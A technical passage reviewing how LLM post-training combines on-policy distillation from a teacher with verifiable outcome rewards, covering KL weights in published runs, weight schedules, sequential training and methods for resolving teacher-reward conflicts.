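### Weights in published runs

Runs that combine a teacher with an outcome reward often put the weight on the reward. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Xiaomi, each token's advantage is

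log-ratio of teacher to student + α × outcome advantage

Dividing by α shows that this is equivalent to β = 1 ÷ α. At α = 1, a response whose reward is one standard deviation above its group's average adds 1 to every token's log-ratio, enough to cancel the penalty on a token that is 2.7 times less likely under the teacher than under the student. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same formula in the later MiMo-V2.5, where the outcome reward is meant to let the student improve beyond the limits of any single teacher. MiMo-V2.5's teachers include a frozen snapshot of the student, which limits drift on prompts where the other teachers would lead the student into unfamiliar text.

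*SMOPD* (2026) adds a distillation loss, with a default weight of 1, to a reward loss. The distillation loss is the forward KL from an equal mixture of teachers, computed on their 16 most likely tokens.

The last column of the table is 1 ÷ β, the number of nats of divergence that one unit of reward or advantage offsets. A larger value means a weaker penalty.

| Run | Anchor | β | Reward side | Nats per unit |
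| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | Starting model | 0.1 | Reward model, variance 1 | 10 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Starting model | 0.03 | Reward model, variance 1 | 33 |
| Liu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Supervised starting model | 0.1 | Reward model | 10 |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting* | Original model | 0.2–0.4, then adaptive | Combined style classifiers | 2.5–5 at the start |
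| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline | Policy that generated the batch | 0.04 | Normalised advantage | 25 |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B teacher | 0.002 | Normalised advantage | 500 |
| *SMOPD* | Mixture of teachers | 1 | Group-based advantage | 1 |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash* and MiMo-V2.5 | One teacher per area | 1 ÷ α | Outcome advantage | α |
| *Motif 3* | One teacher per area | Teacher term only | None | 0 |
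| Yang and colleagues | Student's starting model | 0.8 | Teacher's implicit reward | 1.25 |

In rows with a normalised advantage, a checker's raw reward offsets more divergence than the table suggests. At a success rate of 50%, a right answer scores 2 units of advantage more than a wrong one, and in Xu and colleagues' run that difference offsets 1,000 nats.

Even in common units, the weights on teachers differ by a factor of 500. Xu and colleagues relied mainly on the checker's reward and used the teacher as a small, steady correction, while *SMOPD* uses the second stage of training mainly to merge specialists. The divergences also differ. These weights are more useful for checking units than as defaults. *VASPO* (2026) also lists methods that send some responses to the teacher and the rest to GRPO, so no single weight describes their balance.

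### How far to overshoot a teacher

Yang and colleagues ran the most informative sweep of a teacher's weight. Their Generalized On-Policy Distillation varies λ, the weight on the teacher's implicit reward relative to a third model. This makes β equal to 1/λ, and λ = 1 gives ordinary distillation. The distillation stage has no checker, so λ balances two models and its values do not carry over to training with an outcome reward.

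They used GRPO to train two teachers from Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, one for 500 steps on mathematics and one for 300 steps on code. Then they distilled each teacher back into the original model for 50 steps of 1,024 prompts, with the original as the third model. They tried λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5.

Between 0 and 1, accuracy and response length both rose steadily from the original model's level toward the teacher's. At λ = 1 the student roughly matched the teacher, and at 1.25 it did better:

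| Model | Mathematics, four benchmarks | Code, three benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to tokens whose log-ratios are misleadingly large. The optimum multiplies the teacher's probability by (teacher ÷ third model)^(λ − 1), before rescaling. If the teacher gives an odd token a probability of 0.01 and the third model gives it one in a million, that factor is 10 at λ = 1.25 and 100 at λ = 1.5. The token's probability before rescaling is then 0.1 at λ = 1.25 and 1 at λ = 1.5, which is high enough that it could crowd out the other tokens.

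To test whether the student had beaten the mathematics teacher only because the teacher was undertrained, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 46.9%, still below the student's 48.0%. But when they repeated the experiment with teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 (52.2% against 51.9%), while its lead in code was 1.2 points. Some of the original gain in mathematics therefore probably came from continuing in the direction of the teacher's unfinished training.

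Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 using the same benchmarks they report, so the table above favours that value. They kept it without further tuning in later experiments, which makes those results more convincing. When one student learned from both teachers, λ = 1.25 gave 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on code, compared with 46.4% and 60.6% for λ = 1. Averaging the teachers' weights and extrapolating from the original model did slightly better on code, at 62.6%, but worse on mathematics, at 45.0%.

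The overshoot also helped with a larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the mathematics benchmarks, λ = 1.25 raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1% under ordinary distillation to 25.4%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%. Both remained well below the teacher's 59.7%. The third model here was the student's own starting point, which makes the implicit reward noisier.

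Using the teacher's checkpoint from before its reinforcement learning as the third model should give a cleaner reward. Yang and colleagues had no such checkpoint for the 30B model, so they tested this with their own 4B teachers, a 1.7B student and the original 4B model as the third model. At λ = 1.25, the student's average improved on both mathematics and code compared with using the student's starting model. Using the teacher's earlier checkpoint requires access to it and a forward pass through a model larger than the student.

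## Changing the weight during training, or using the signals in turn

A sweep over β selects one value for the whole run. When the anchor is a teacher, a single value may not suit every stage of training, because a student that seldom succeeds has much to learn from the teacher, but once it surpasses the teacher, matching it makes the student worse. Alternatives include lowering the teacher's weight as training proceeds, making the weight depend on accuracy, and training on the teacher first and the reward afterwards.

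### Why one weight may not suit the whole run

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, work out how one small update on the combined objective changes the student's average reward. Their teacher term is the forward KL at each position of the student's own responses. To first order,

change in reward ≈ step size × Σ (E_student[A²] + β × E_teacher[A])

where the sum runs over the positions in a response. A is a token's advantage for this particular student: its success rate if it takes that token and finishes the response by itself, minus its success rate before choosing. The first average uses the student's token probabilities and the second uses the teacher's. The reward's contribution is an average of squares, so it is never negative. The teacher's contribution is positive only if the tokens the teacher prefers help this student.

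Suppose a single token decides whether the answer is right. The student picks the right token with probability s and the teacher picks it with probability 0.7. The change in reward is then proportional to

s × (1 − s) + β × (0.7 − s)

When s is 0.01, the reward contributes only 0.0099, because the student has almost no successes to learn from, and the teacher contributes 0.69 × β. Once s passes 0.7, the teacher's contribution turns negative, and progress stops where the two contributions cancel:

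| β | Rate of progress at s = 0.01 | Success rate at which progress stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.010 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 97.2% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 83.7% |

With β = 1, the student initially improves about 70 times as fast as with the reward alone, but it stalls at 84%, the optimum for that β. If every run reached its optimum, only the final weight would matter. Schedules matter because real runs are too short to get there, so the speed of the early updates affects where the student finishes.

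In Sabbaghi and colleagues' mathematics runs, distillation improved quickly and then levelled off, while GRPO improved more slowly. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B straight from pre-training, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained with GRPO. Distillation earned slightly more reward at first, but GRPO overtook it. The final averages on six mathematics benchmarks were 30.8% for distillation and 31.3% for GRPO.

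However, a weak student does not always benefit from the teacher immediately. Sabbaghi and colleagues give an example with a safe route and a difficult one. In one version, the student completes the safe route nine times in ten and the difficult route one time in ten. It takes the safe route 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.82. The teacher completes either route nine times in ten and takes the difficult route 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.90. On the first small update, the reward contributes 0.15 and the teacher contributes −0.56 × β, so any β above 0.26 makes the student worse, because the teacher pushes the student toward the difficult route before it can complete that route reliably. Matching the teacher completely would still raise the student's average reward from 0.82 to 0.90, so an early dip in reward is weak evidence against a teacher.

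### Annealing the teacher's weight

The idea of reducing a teacher's influence during training is older than its use in language models. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on reward plus a term for matching a teacher agent's action probabilities. They let that term's weight shrink during training so that the students could surpass their teachers.

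Xu and colleagues brought the idea to reasoning models. They compared constant weights of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 with one that falls in a straight line to a floor:

β = max(0.005 − 0.00005 × step, 0.001)

With a constant 0.005, responses lengthened rapidly and earned less reward, probably because more of them hit the length limit. With 0.001, length grew steadily but the student made less use of the teacher. The falling weight worked best. Its responses were about as long as with a constant 0.002, and fewer of them hit the limit. These are the scores after 280 updates with each method:

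| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting student) | 30.8% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers | 33.5% | 24.6% | 51.5% |
| GRPO alone | 38.3% | 27.1% | 54.6% |
| On-policy distillation alone | 41.0% | 29.1% | 56.1% |
| Both, β = 0.002 | 42.1% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Both, β falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 42.9% | 29.6% | 57.2% |

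Annealing added 0.4 points to the average, a gain small enough to be chance. The gain may also come partly from the size of the weight rather than from changing it during training. The schedule reaches its floor after 80 updates, so β averages about 0.0016 over the run, between two of the constants that Xu and colleagues tried. A constant 0.0016 might have worked as well. They also compared the weights partly by accuracy on AIME 2024, which slightly favours the winner on that benchmark.

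The comparison with each signal alone is more reliable because Xu and colleagues also equalised training time. In the roughly 80 hours that the combined run needed for 280 updates, distillation completed about 200 and GRPO about 460. The combined run still had the highest accuracy on AIME 2024, while GRPO and distillation were about equal. Distillation alone also produced answers more than 6,000 tokens longer on that benchmark than the combined run, so the distilled model needs more compute to answer. The gains depended on the teacher. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, which scores 55.5% on AIME 2024 compared with 69.8% for the usual one, the combined run beat GRPO by only 1.1 points.

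The annealed combination also did well on Qwen2.5-3B, averaging 32.5% and beating both GRPO and distillation on all six benchmarks. This shows that combining the signals helped, but Xu and colleagues give no constant-weight result for that student, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributed.

### Tying the weight to accuracy

A schedule based on the step count does not depend on how well the student is doing. Xu and colleagues also tried using the student's results, by dropping the teacher term from every response the checker marks correct. In a correct response, the reward raises the probability of every token, while the teacher term lowers the probability of tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Dropping the teacher term removes this conflict. Accuracy stayed about the same, and responses to AIME 2024 problems became more than 10% shorter.

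A stricter rule kept the teacher only for groups in which all 16 responses were wrong. It brought little improvement, perhaps because it can nearly eliminate the teacher's influence on problems that the student still fails most of the time. If the student solves a problem with probability p, the first rule keeps the teacher on a share 1 − p of the responses, and the stricter rule keeps it on a share (1 − p)¹⁶ of the groups. At a success rate of 10%, those shares are 90% and 19%. At 30%, they are 70% and 0.3%.

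Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, make the weight itself a function of accuracy. In each batch the program computes

β_batch = β × ρ(mean accuracy of the batch)

where ρ is a smooth function that rises with accuracy and stays between two positive limits. If ρ were 0.5 + accuracy, for instance, a batch with 20% correct responses would use 0.7 × β and a batch with 80% correct would use 1.3 × β. The limits keep the penalty from vanishing on hard batches or growing out of proportion on easy ones.

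This weight rises with accuracy, whereas Xu and colleagues' weight falls as training proceeds, because the two methods use different anchors. EXPO penalises divergence from a frozen reference model. Lin and colleagues argue that a failing policy has to move away from the reference to find new approaches, while a succeeding one should stay where it is. Xu and colleagues' anchor is a teacher, which is most useful when the student is failing. Either rule would therefore work against its purpose if applied to the other kind of anchor.

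I find the argument for tightening less convincing than the argument for loosening. Batch accuracy measures the current policy, and the reference model does not improve as the policy does. If the policy has learned to solve problems the reference cannot, its accuracy will be high, and a larger β will pull it harder toward the weaker model.

EXPO's average pass@32 on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than GRPO's by 2.7 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.2 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 8B model scored 76.7% with EXPO and 63.3% with GRPO, a difference of four problems out of 30. Its single-attempt accuracy there was 3.3 points higher with EXPO.

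These figures do not isolate the effect of the weight rule, because EXPO also changes which problems the policy trains on, and much of the gain could come from that. EXPO favours problems that the policy currently solves about half the time. This alone would produce more groups with both right and wrong responses, and so more signal from the reward. It also tends to keep batch accuracy near 50%, so ρ changes less.

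### Whether the plain sum beats its parts

Xu and colleagues' results favour adding the two signals, but those of most later studies do not. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher, and included Xu and colleagues' method among their baselines. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) added GRPO to distillation for two students, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that reinforcement learning had already improved at mathematics. Chen and Pang added a full-vocabulary reverse-KL loss to REINFORCE++, which resembles GRPO but computes advantages from the whole batch instead of from groups.

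| Study | Student | Reward alone | Distillation alone | Weighted sum | Measured on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B-8K | 54.6% | 56.1% | 56.8% (57.2% annealed) | Six mathematics sets |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 30.8% | 32.5% (annealed) | Six mathematics sets |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.3% | 32.1% forward KL, 32.6% reverse KL | 25.0% | AIME 2024 |
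| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Not compared | 64.71% | 64.75% | Eight mathematics sets |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Not compared | 50.88% | 50.97% | Eight mathematics sets |
| Chen and Pang | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 25.7% | 27.5% | 26.1% (best of three weights) | Three mathematics sets |

In Sabbaghi and colleagues' study, the gap between the sum and distillation is largest on competition problems. The sum raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 25.0%, but distillation raised it by about 7 points more. The sum did learn the training task. On held-out problems from the training collection, it scored 72.8%, between the two versions of distillation (72.0% and 73.2%) and slightly above GRPO (71.8%). In the coding runs, it scored about the same on HumanEval (71.5%) as GRPO (71.8%) and forward-KL distillation (71.3%).

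Shi and colleagues' averages barely changed, but scores on individual benchmarks moved more, in both directions. For the 4B student, adding GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score by 1.5 points and lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2.7. For the 1.7B student, AIME 2024 fell by 1.0 and AIME 2025 rose by 2.5. Each set has 30 problems, so these differences look like noise rather than an effect of GRPO.

### Why the results differ

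One difference between these papers is which method each group proposed and tuned. Xu and colleagues proposed the sum, and it performed best in their experiments. The other three groups used it as a baseline for methods meant to replace it. Sabbaghi and colleagues and Shi and colleagues do not report the weight they gave the teacher. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' paper, the sum scored 25.0%, much closer to GRPO's 22.3% than to distillation's 32%, as would be expected if the teacher's weight were very small. Their result shows that a sum can gain little from a good teacher, but it is weak evidence about how well a sum with the best weight would perform.

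Chen and Pang tested three weights, averaging three runs at each. Weights of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 gave accuracies of 25.9%, 26.1% and 25.8%. This is the best evidence against the plain sum, but they did not test weights above 0.6. As the weight grows, the teacher term dominates the update and the run approaches distillation alone, which scored 27.5%. Accuracy should therefore rise again somewhere above 0.6, and the best weight may lie in that range. Their result rules out a good sum only at weights where the reward still strongly influences the update.

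Whether the sum of reward and distillation beats both of its parts also depends on the estimator. When Chen and Pang used sampled log-ratios inside the advantage, the sum scored 27.3%, against 24.8% for distillation from sampled tokens and 25.7% for the reward alone. Xu and colleagues used sampled tokens for both distillation and the sum, so part of the gain they found may come from comparing the sum with a noisy form of distillation. However, they drew 16 responses per prompt, which averages out more of the noise than Chen and Pang's single response did.

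Sampled log-ratios need a small weight because they can be very large. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is −11.5. At β = 0.2 it contributes −2.3 to the token's update, more than the reward usually does, while at Xu and colleagues' weight of 0.002 it contributes −0.02. In Chen and Pang's sweep, accuracy fell from 27.3% at β = 0.2 to 26.9% at 0.6, 25.2% at 1.2 and 24.4% at 2. The last two accuracies are lower than that from training on the reward alone. *SAF-OPD* (2026) reports that adding the two advantages with a fixed coefficient caused entropy to collapse. It attributes the collapse partly to such large log-ratios, which can erase the reward's signal, and partly to a timing mismatch between the two signals.

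The teacher's own training also matters. Shi and colleagues' 4B student was Qwen3-4B, and their teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Matching that teacher already maximises its implicit reward, which came from a mathematics checker, so adding a mathematics checker to the student's run supplies much of the same information in a sparser form. With groups of four, the reward also often gave no signal because the answers in a group were all right or all wrong. This happened in about 65% of groups in a run of Shi and colleagues' own method on the 1.7B student. The 4B student trained by distillation alone finished at 64.7%, slightly above its teacher's 64.2%, so there was little left to gain from the teacher's behaviour either.

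Differences in training budget explain less of the disagreement about the plain sum. It performed best in Xu and colleagues' comparison at both equal updates and equal time. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates, with eight responses per prompt for GRPO and the sum and four for distillation, so the sum did not have the disadvantage of a smaller group. Chen and Pang matched the number of responses. More likely, a plain sum helps when the teacher term is noisy or weak enough for the reward to add something, and hurts when accurate distillation could be enough on its own.

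### Distillation first, then the reward

Chen and Pang also tried the two signals in turn, giving the student one pass through the prompts with full-vocabulary distillation and then a second pass with the reward alone. Accuracy reached 28.4%, compared with 27.5% for two passes of distillation, 25.7% for two passes of reward and 26.1% for the best full-vocabulary sum. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 43.6%, compared with 41.3% for distillation and 39.9% for the sum. The three sequential runs scored between 27.8% and 28.9%, so the lead over the sum is well outside the variation between runs, while the lead over distillation is modest. One of the methods that replace the plain sum reached 29.3%. Chen and Pang cite *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026), which also found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning was more accurate than the joint combinations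 tested.

Using the signals in turn, first only the teacher and then only the reward, is the most extreme schedule. In the single-token example, the teacher can raise the student's success rate from 1% to nearly 70%. The reward's contribution at that point is 0.21, about 20 times what it was at the start, and the teacher no longer keeps the success rate below 100%. A sum with a constant weight has to give up some early speed or some final accuracy.

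The first phase can be useful even when accuracy hardly changes. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), the original model and the distilled one had almost the same pass@k at every k on text problems, yet they scored differently after reinforcement learning. On problems with images, the student distilled with forward KL and the one distilled with reverse KL both had a pass@64 of 92.68%, but the forward-KL student scored 1.85 points higher after reinforcement learning. Pass@k measures how many problems a student can solve in k attempts, so two students with equal pass@k may solve different problems or reason in different ways. Using pass@k alone to choose a checkpoint for the reward phase could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

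Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, extend the sequence to the teacher. They assume that problems with checkable answers are scarce and ask which model should train on them. Their workflow has four stages:

1. Train the teacher with GRPO on the labelled problems.
2. Have the teacher write responses, and train the student on them with the forward KL.
3. Have the student write responses, and train it to match the teacher with the reverse KL.
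4. If some labelled problems remain unused, train the student on those with GRPO.

Stage 2 is there because an untrained student and a teacher fresh from reinforcement learning may differ so much that a few tokens with huge log-ratios dominate the updates in stage 3. Training on the teacher's text first brings the two closer. Here are the results for Qwen3-1.7B with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, before stage 4:

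| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Without stage 1 (teacher has no reinforcement learning) | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Without stage 2 (no training on the teacher's text) | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Without stage 3 (only training on the teacher's text) | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| GRPO on the student alone | 75.9% | 19.8% |

Training the teacher with reinforcement learning made by far the largest difference. The methods ranked in the same order with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and with a Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. On MATH, the Llama student scored 55.4% with the teacher as released, 59.8% with GRPO and no teacher, and 62.1% with the teacher after GRPO. On coding problems, distilling from a teacher trained with GRPO beat training the student with GRPO by 3.3 points on HumanEval and 3.8 on MBPP.

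Distilling from a plain Qwen3-8B teacher thus left Sang and colleagues' student well behind GRPO, whereas Chen and Pang's student averaged 27.5% with either method. The difference is probably due to the students' starting points. Chen and Pang started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which averaged only 13.5% on their benchmarks and so had much to learn. Sang and colleagues started from Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been post-trained. As in Li and colleagues' experiments with the R1-Distill models, a larger model from the same series may have had little new to teach it.

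Sang and colleagues held the number of labelled problems fixed, but training an 8B teacher with GRPO takes much more computation than training a 1.7B student. They also did not test a weighted sum, so their results support the order of the stages but do not show that separate stages beat a joint run.

### When to switch

Sang and colleagues' rule is to start the student's own reinforcement learning only after distillation, and only on new problems. They tested it by splitting the labelled problems in half. With the 8B teacher, the student reached 75.4% on MATH-500 after stages 1 to 3 on the first half, and GRPO on the second half raised that to 78.5%. The same number of extra updates on the first half gave 75.7%, so the gain came from the new problems rather than longer training. With the 14B teacher, the student scored 76.3% after stages 1 to 3, 78.7% after GRPO on the second half, and 75.6%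 after extra updates on the first half.

It isn't clear that holding problems back for the student is worthwhile. With the 8B teacher, spending all of them on the first three stages gave 79.3%, slightly more than the 78.5% from saving half for the student. With the 14B teacher, the two choices were nearly equal, at 78.6% and 78.7%. A team that trains its own teacher can reasonably use all its labeled problems for that, but if it downloads a teacher already trained on a reward, it can keep them for the student.

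The rule determines which stage comes next but doesn't give a number of updates. Chen and Pang switched halfway through the run, the only switching point they tested. A better guide is how much the model can still learn from each signal. It has little left to learn from distillation when held-out accuracy levels off and the overlap between the student's and teacher's likely tokens stops rising. The reward becomes informative when groups contain both right and wrong responses. With eight responses per prompt, only 8% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 1%, 34% at 5% and 83% at 20%. Switching at 1% would leave most groups without a reward signal, so easier problems or a longer first phase would be better, even if the distillation curve had already flattened.

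A short trial is a more reliable way than pass@k to find the checkpoint that will improve most. The team saves several checkpoints from the distillation run, trains each on the reward for the same small number of updates, and compares them on held-out problems. The comparison should also include a run with a small constant teacher weight. If that run does as well as the best two-phase run, the second phase is unnecessary. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, using a small constant weight also kept answers shorter than distillation did.

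## When the teacher and the reward disagree

Suppose a student answers a problem correctly, and its response contains a token that the student gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave 0.1. The reward raises the token's probability, while the teacher term lowers it in proportion to the log-ratio, ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = −1.39. If the advantage is 1 and the teacher term has weight β, the combined update on the token is 1 − 1.39 × β, so the token becomes more likely only if β is below 0.72. The opposite conflict occurs when the response is wrong and contains a token that the student gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave 0.6. The reward then lowers the token's probability, while the teacher term raises it with a strength of 1.10 × β.

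*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin et al.) reports that the teacher and the reward conflicted on nearly half of a 4-billion-parameter student's tokens during training, and on 40% to 44% of a 1.7-billion-parameter student's. Random signs would conflict about half the time, so the count suggests that the sign of a single token's log-ratio is only weakly related to whether the response is correct. The count also doesn't show which signal is wrong, because a correct response can contain a needless detour and an incorrect one can contain many sound steps before the mistake.

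### Giving the student the teacher's token

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the teacher's choices directly. They took 512 responses to mathematics problems by a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, replaced one token in each with the teacher's most likely token, and let the student finish from there. They picked the position either at random or where the KL divergence between teacher and student was largest. They tested two teachers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the student itself with privileged information in its prompt.

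| Teacher | Position replaced | Wrong answer became right | No change | Right answer became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Random | 6.9% | 85.1% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Greatest disagreement | 9.6% | 80.6% | 9.8% |
| Student with privileged information | Random | 8.6% | 83.4% | 8.0% |
| Student with privileged information | Greatest disagreement | 9.0% | 81.4% | 9.6% |

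Across 512 responses, replacing the student's token with the larger teacher's at the point of greatest disagreement helped in 9.6% of cases and harmed in 9.8%, a difference of one response. But the study has no control in which the student restarts from its own token. The student finished each altered response by always taking its most likely token. If it had sampled the original responses at random, some answers would have changed even without the teacher's token.

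Ordinary distillation from the same teacher also more than doubled this student's score on AIME 2024. Replacing one token is a poor model of distillation, which makes thousands of small updates, after which the student can also carry out the steps that follow. The study is better evidence that a teacher's token may not help a student that has to continue alone.

### How a better teacher can lower the reward

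Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that adding a reward does not remove this problem. For any fixed β above zero, there is a task in which the teacher has a higher reward than the student, yet every sufficiently small update on reward plus forward-KL distillation lowers the student's reward (Lemma 5.4).

The proof uses the previous section's task, which has a safe route and a difficult one. The student takes the difficult route 10% of the time and completes it in 10% of those attempts. For the teacher, both figures are 90%. Each model completes the safe route in 90% of its attempts.

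If the student takes the difficult route, its expected reward drops from 0.82 to 0.10, so that choice has an advantage of −0.72. The safe route has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.82 = +0.08. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the advantage is 0.9 × (−0.72) + 0.1 × 0.08 = −0.64. The same calculation at each later decision, weighted by how often the student gets there, gives the full effect of a small update:

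| Decision | How often the student reaches it | Reward's contribution | Teacher's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a route | 100% | 0.058 | −0.64 × β |
| Finishing the difficult route | 10% | 0.009 | +0.08 × β |
| Finishing the safe route | 90% | 0.081 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.148 | −0.56 × β |

The teacher does help the student finish the difficult route, but the student is rarely there to benefit. The totals give the threshold of β = 0.26 mentioned earlier. To defeat a smaller β, the proof makes the 10% figures smaller and the 90% figures correspondingly larger:

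| Student's chance of taking the difficult route, and of finishing it | Student's reward | Teacher's reward | β above which reward falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.0020 |

In this family of tasks, a small weight does harm only when the student already succeeds almost every time and the teacher is barely better. By the lemma, each β is harmful on some task, but this does not mean that every β is harmful on a given task. Each task in the table has a range of harmless weights.

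The lemma also covers only a single small update, so it doesn't establish where training ends. With distillation alone, the exact update that Sabbaghi and colleagues analyse moves the student the same fraction of the way toward the teacher at every decision. In the first version of the task, repeated updates lower the reward from 0.82 to a low of 0.70 a little before the student is halfway to the teacher. The reward returns to 0.82 after seven-eighths of the distance and then rises to the teacher's 0.90, so the student ends up worse off only if training stops before the seven-eighths point.

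### Letting the checker set the direction

The simplest remedy is to discard the teacher's signal wherever it conflicts with the outcome. Lin and colleagues call their version OPDVR. It replaces the log-ratio in ordinary distillation with

max(0, log-ratio) if the response is correct

min(0, log-ratio) if the response is wrong

In a correct response, the update raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the teacher than under the student. In a wrong response, it lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the student than under the teacher. Other tokens get no update. The checker determines the direction of the update and the log-ratio determines its size, so there is no β to set.

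Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model. Compared with ordinary distillation, the gate raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 49.1%, though accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.5% to 84.7%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose from 20.9% to 22.8%.

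They also reversed the gate, training only on the tokens that OPDVR discards. Accuracy was 44.6%, well below ordinary distillation but still above the untrained student's 42.0%. The student therefore learned something from the conflicting tokens, and the gate helps by removing a signal that is weaker and noisier than the rest but not simply wrong. The gate also gives up much of the teacher's value on hard problems, because when every response is wrong, OPDVR can lower the probability of the student's bad choices but cannot directly raise the probability of the teacher's better ones.

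A gentler approach keeps the reward's direction everywhere and uses the teacher only to change the size of each token's update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, multiply the advantage of each token by a weight, which they compute in three steps:

1. Divide the teacher's probability for the token by the student's, and clip the ratio to a fixed range.
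2. Divide by the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response, so that the weights neither strengthen nor weaken the response as a whole.
3. Use the result only if the response has a positive advantage. Otherwise set the weight to 1, which leaves ordinary GRPO.

The second step is necessary because the student wrote the text, so its tokens tend to be more likely under the student than under the teacher. Without this step, the weights would be mostly below 1 and successful responses would count for too little. Skipping it lowered scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points on ten mathematics benchmarks. Skipping the third step lowered them by 6.4 points for one student and 8.8 for another. Wang and colleagues explain that in a failed response, giving more weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher penalizes those tokens more, which moves the student away from the teacher.

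The complete method, Distilled RL, raised Qwen3-4B to 59.0%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 56.0% for distillation. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose reasoning differs more from the teacher's, the lead over GRPO was larger, at 40.0% to 36.9%. Wang and colleagues call this pairing distillation across model families, but the student is itself a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned.

Although the student learned from the teacher only on successes, the share of prompts on which every response was wrong fell faster in their runs than with GRPO or distillation. Methods learned on solved problems apparently carried over to problems the student had always failed. A second test used the student itself as the teacher and varied only the teacher's sampling temperature to steer entropy toward 0.5. The student's entropy moved toward that target even though the reward did not depend on entropy, which shows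 that the multiplier passes on information the checker does not provide.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, apply a multiplier when the teacher is the student with the answer in its prompt. They had found that ordinary self-distillation peaks within 10 to 20 updates and then deteriorates. The trained model also began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. They show that the distillation loss splits into two parts:

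loss = the part the student can reduce + the information the hidden solution gives about the next token

The student cannot see the solution, so it can never remove the second part. That part's gradient averages to zero over all possible solutions, but each update uses only one. The resulting errors can accumulate until the model effectively memorises which solution goes with which question.

Their method, RLSD, therefore keeps the solution out of the update's direction. The token's advantage becomes

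A × (1 − λ + λ × w)

where w is the teacher's probability divided by the student's in a successful response, and the inverse in a failed one, clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. In a failed response, tokens that the answer makes less likely thus take more of the blame. λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 updates. The teacher's weights are a copy of the student's, refreshed every ten updates.

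After 200 updates on problems with images, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks with RLSD, 53.9% with GRPO and 52.5% with self-distillation. The gain over GRPO is surprisingly large, given that with these settings the teacher never changes a token's update by more than 10% and the last 150 updates are plain GRPO. The result needs repeating with several random seeds before anyone relies on it.

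### Redistributing credit around the reward's mean

Chen and Pang allow the teacher to reverse the reward's direction at individual tokens, but not for the response as a whole. At each position, their Residual Advantage method first takes the teacher's probability minus the student's for every token in the vocabulary. It then computes

g = difference for the sampled token − average difference under the student's probabilities

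and gives the token the advantage

A + λ × (g − average of g over the response)

The term in brackets averages zero over the response, so the average advantage is still A. The teacher therefore changes only how credit is distributed within the response, while the total credit depends on the checker.

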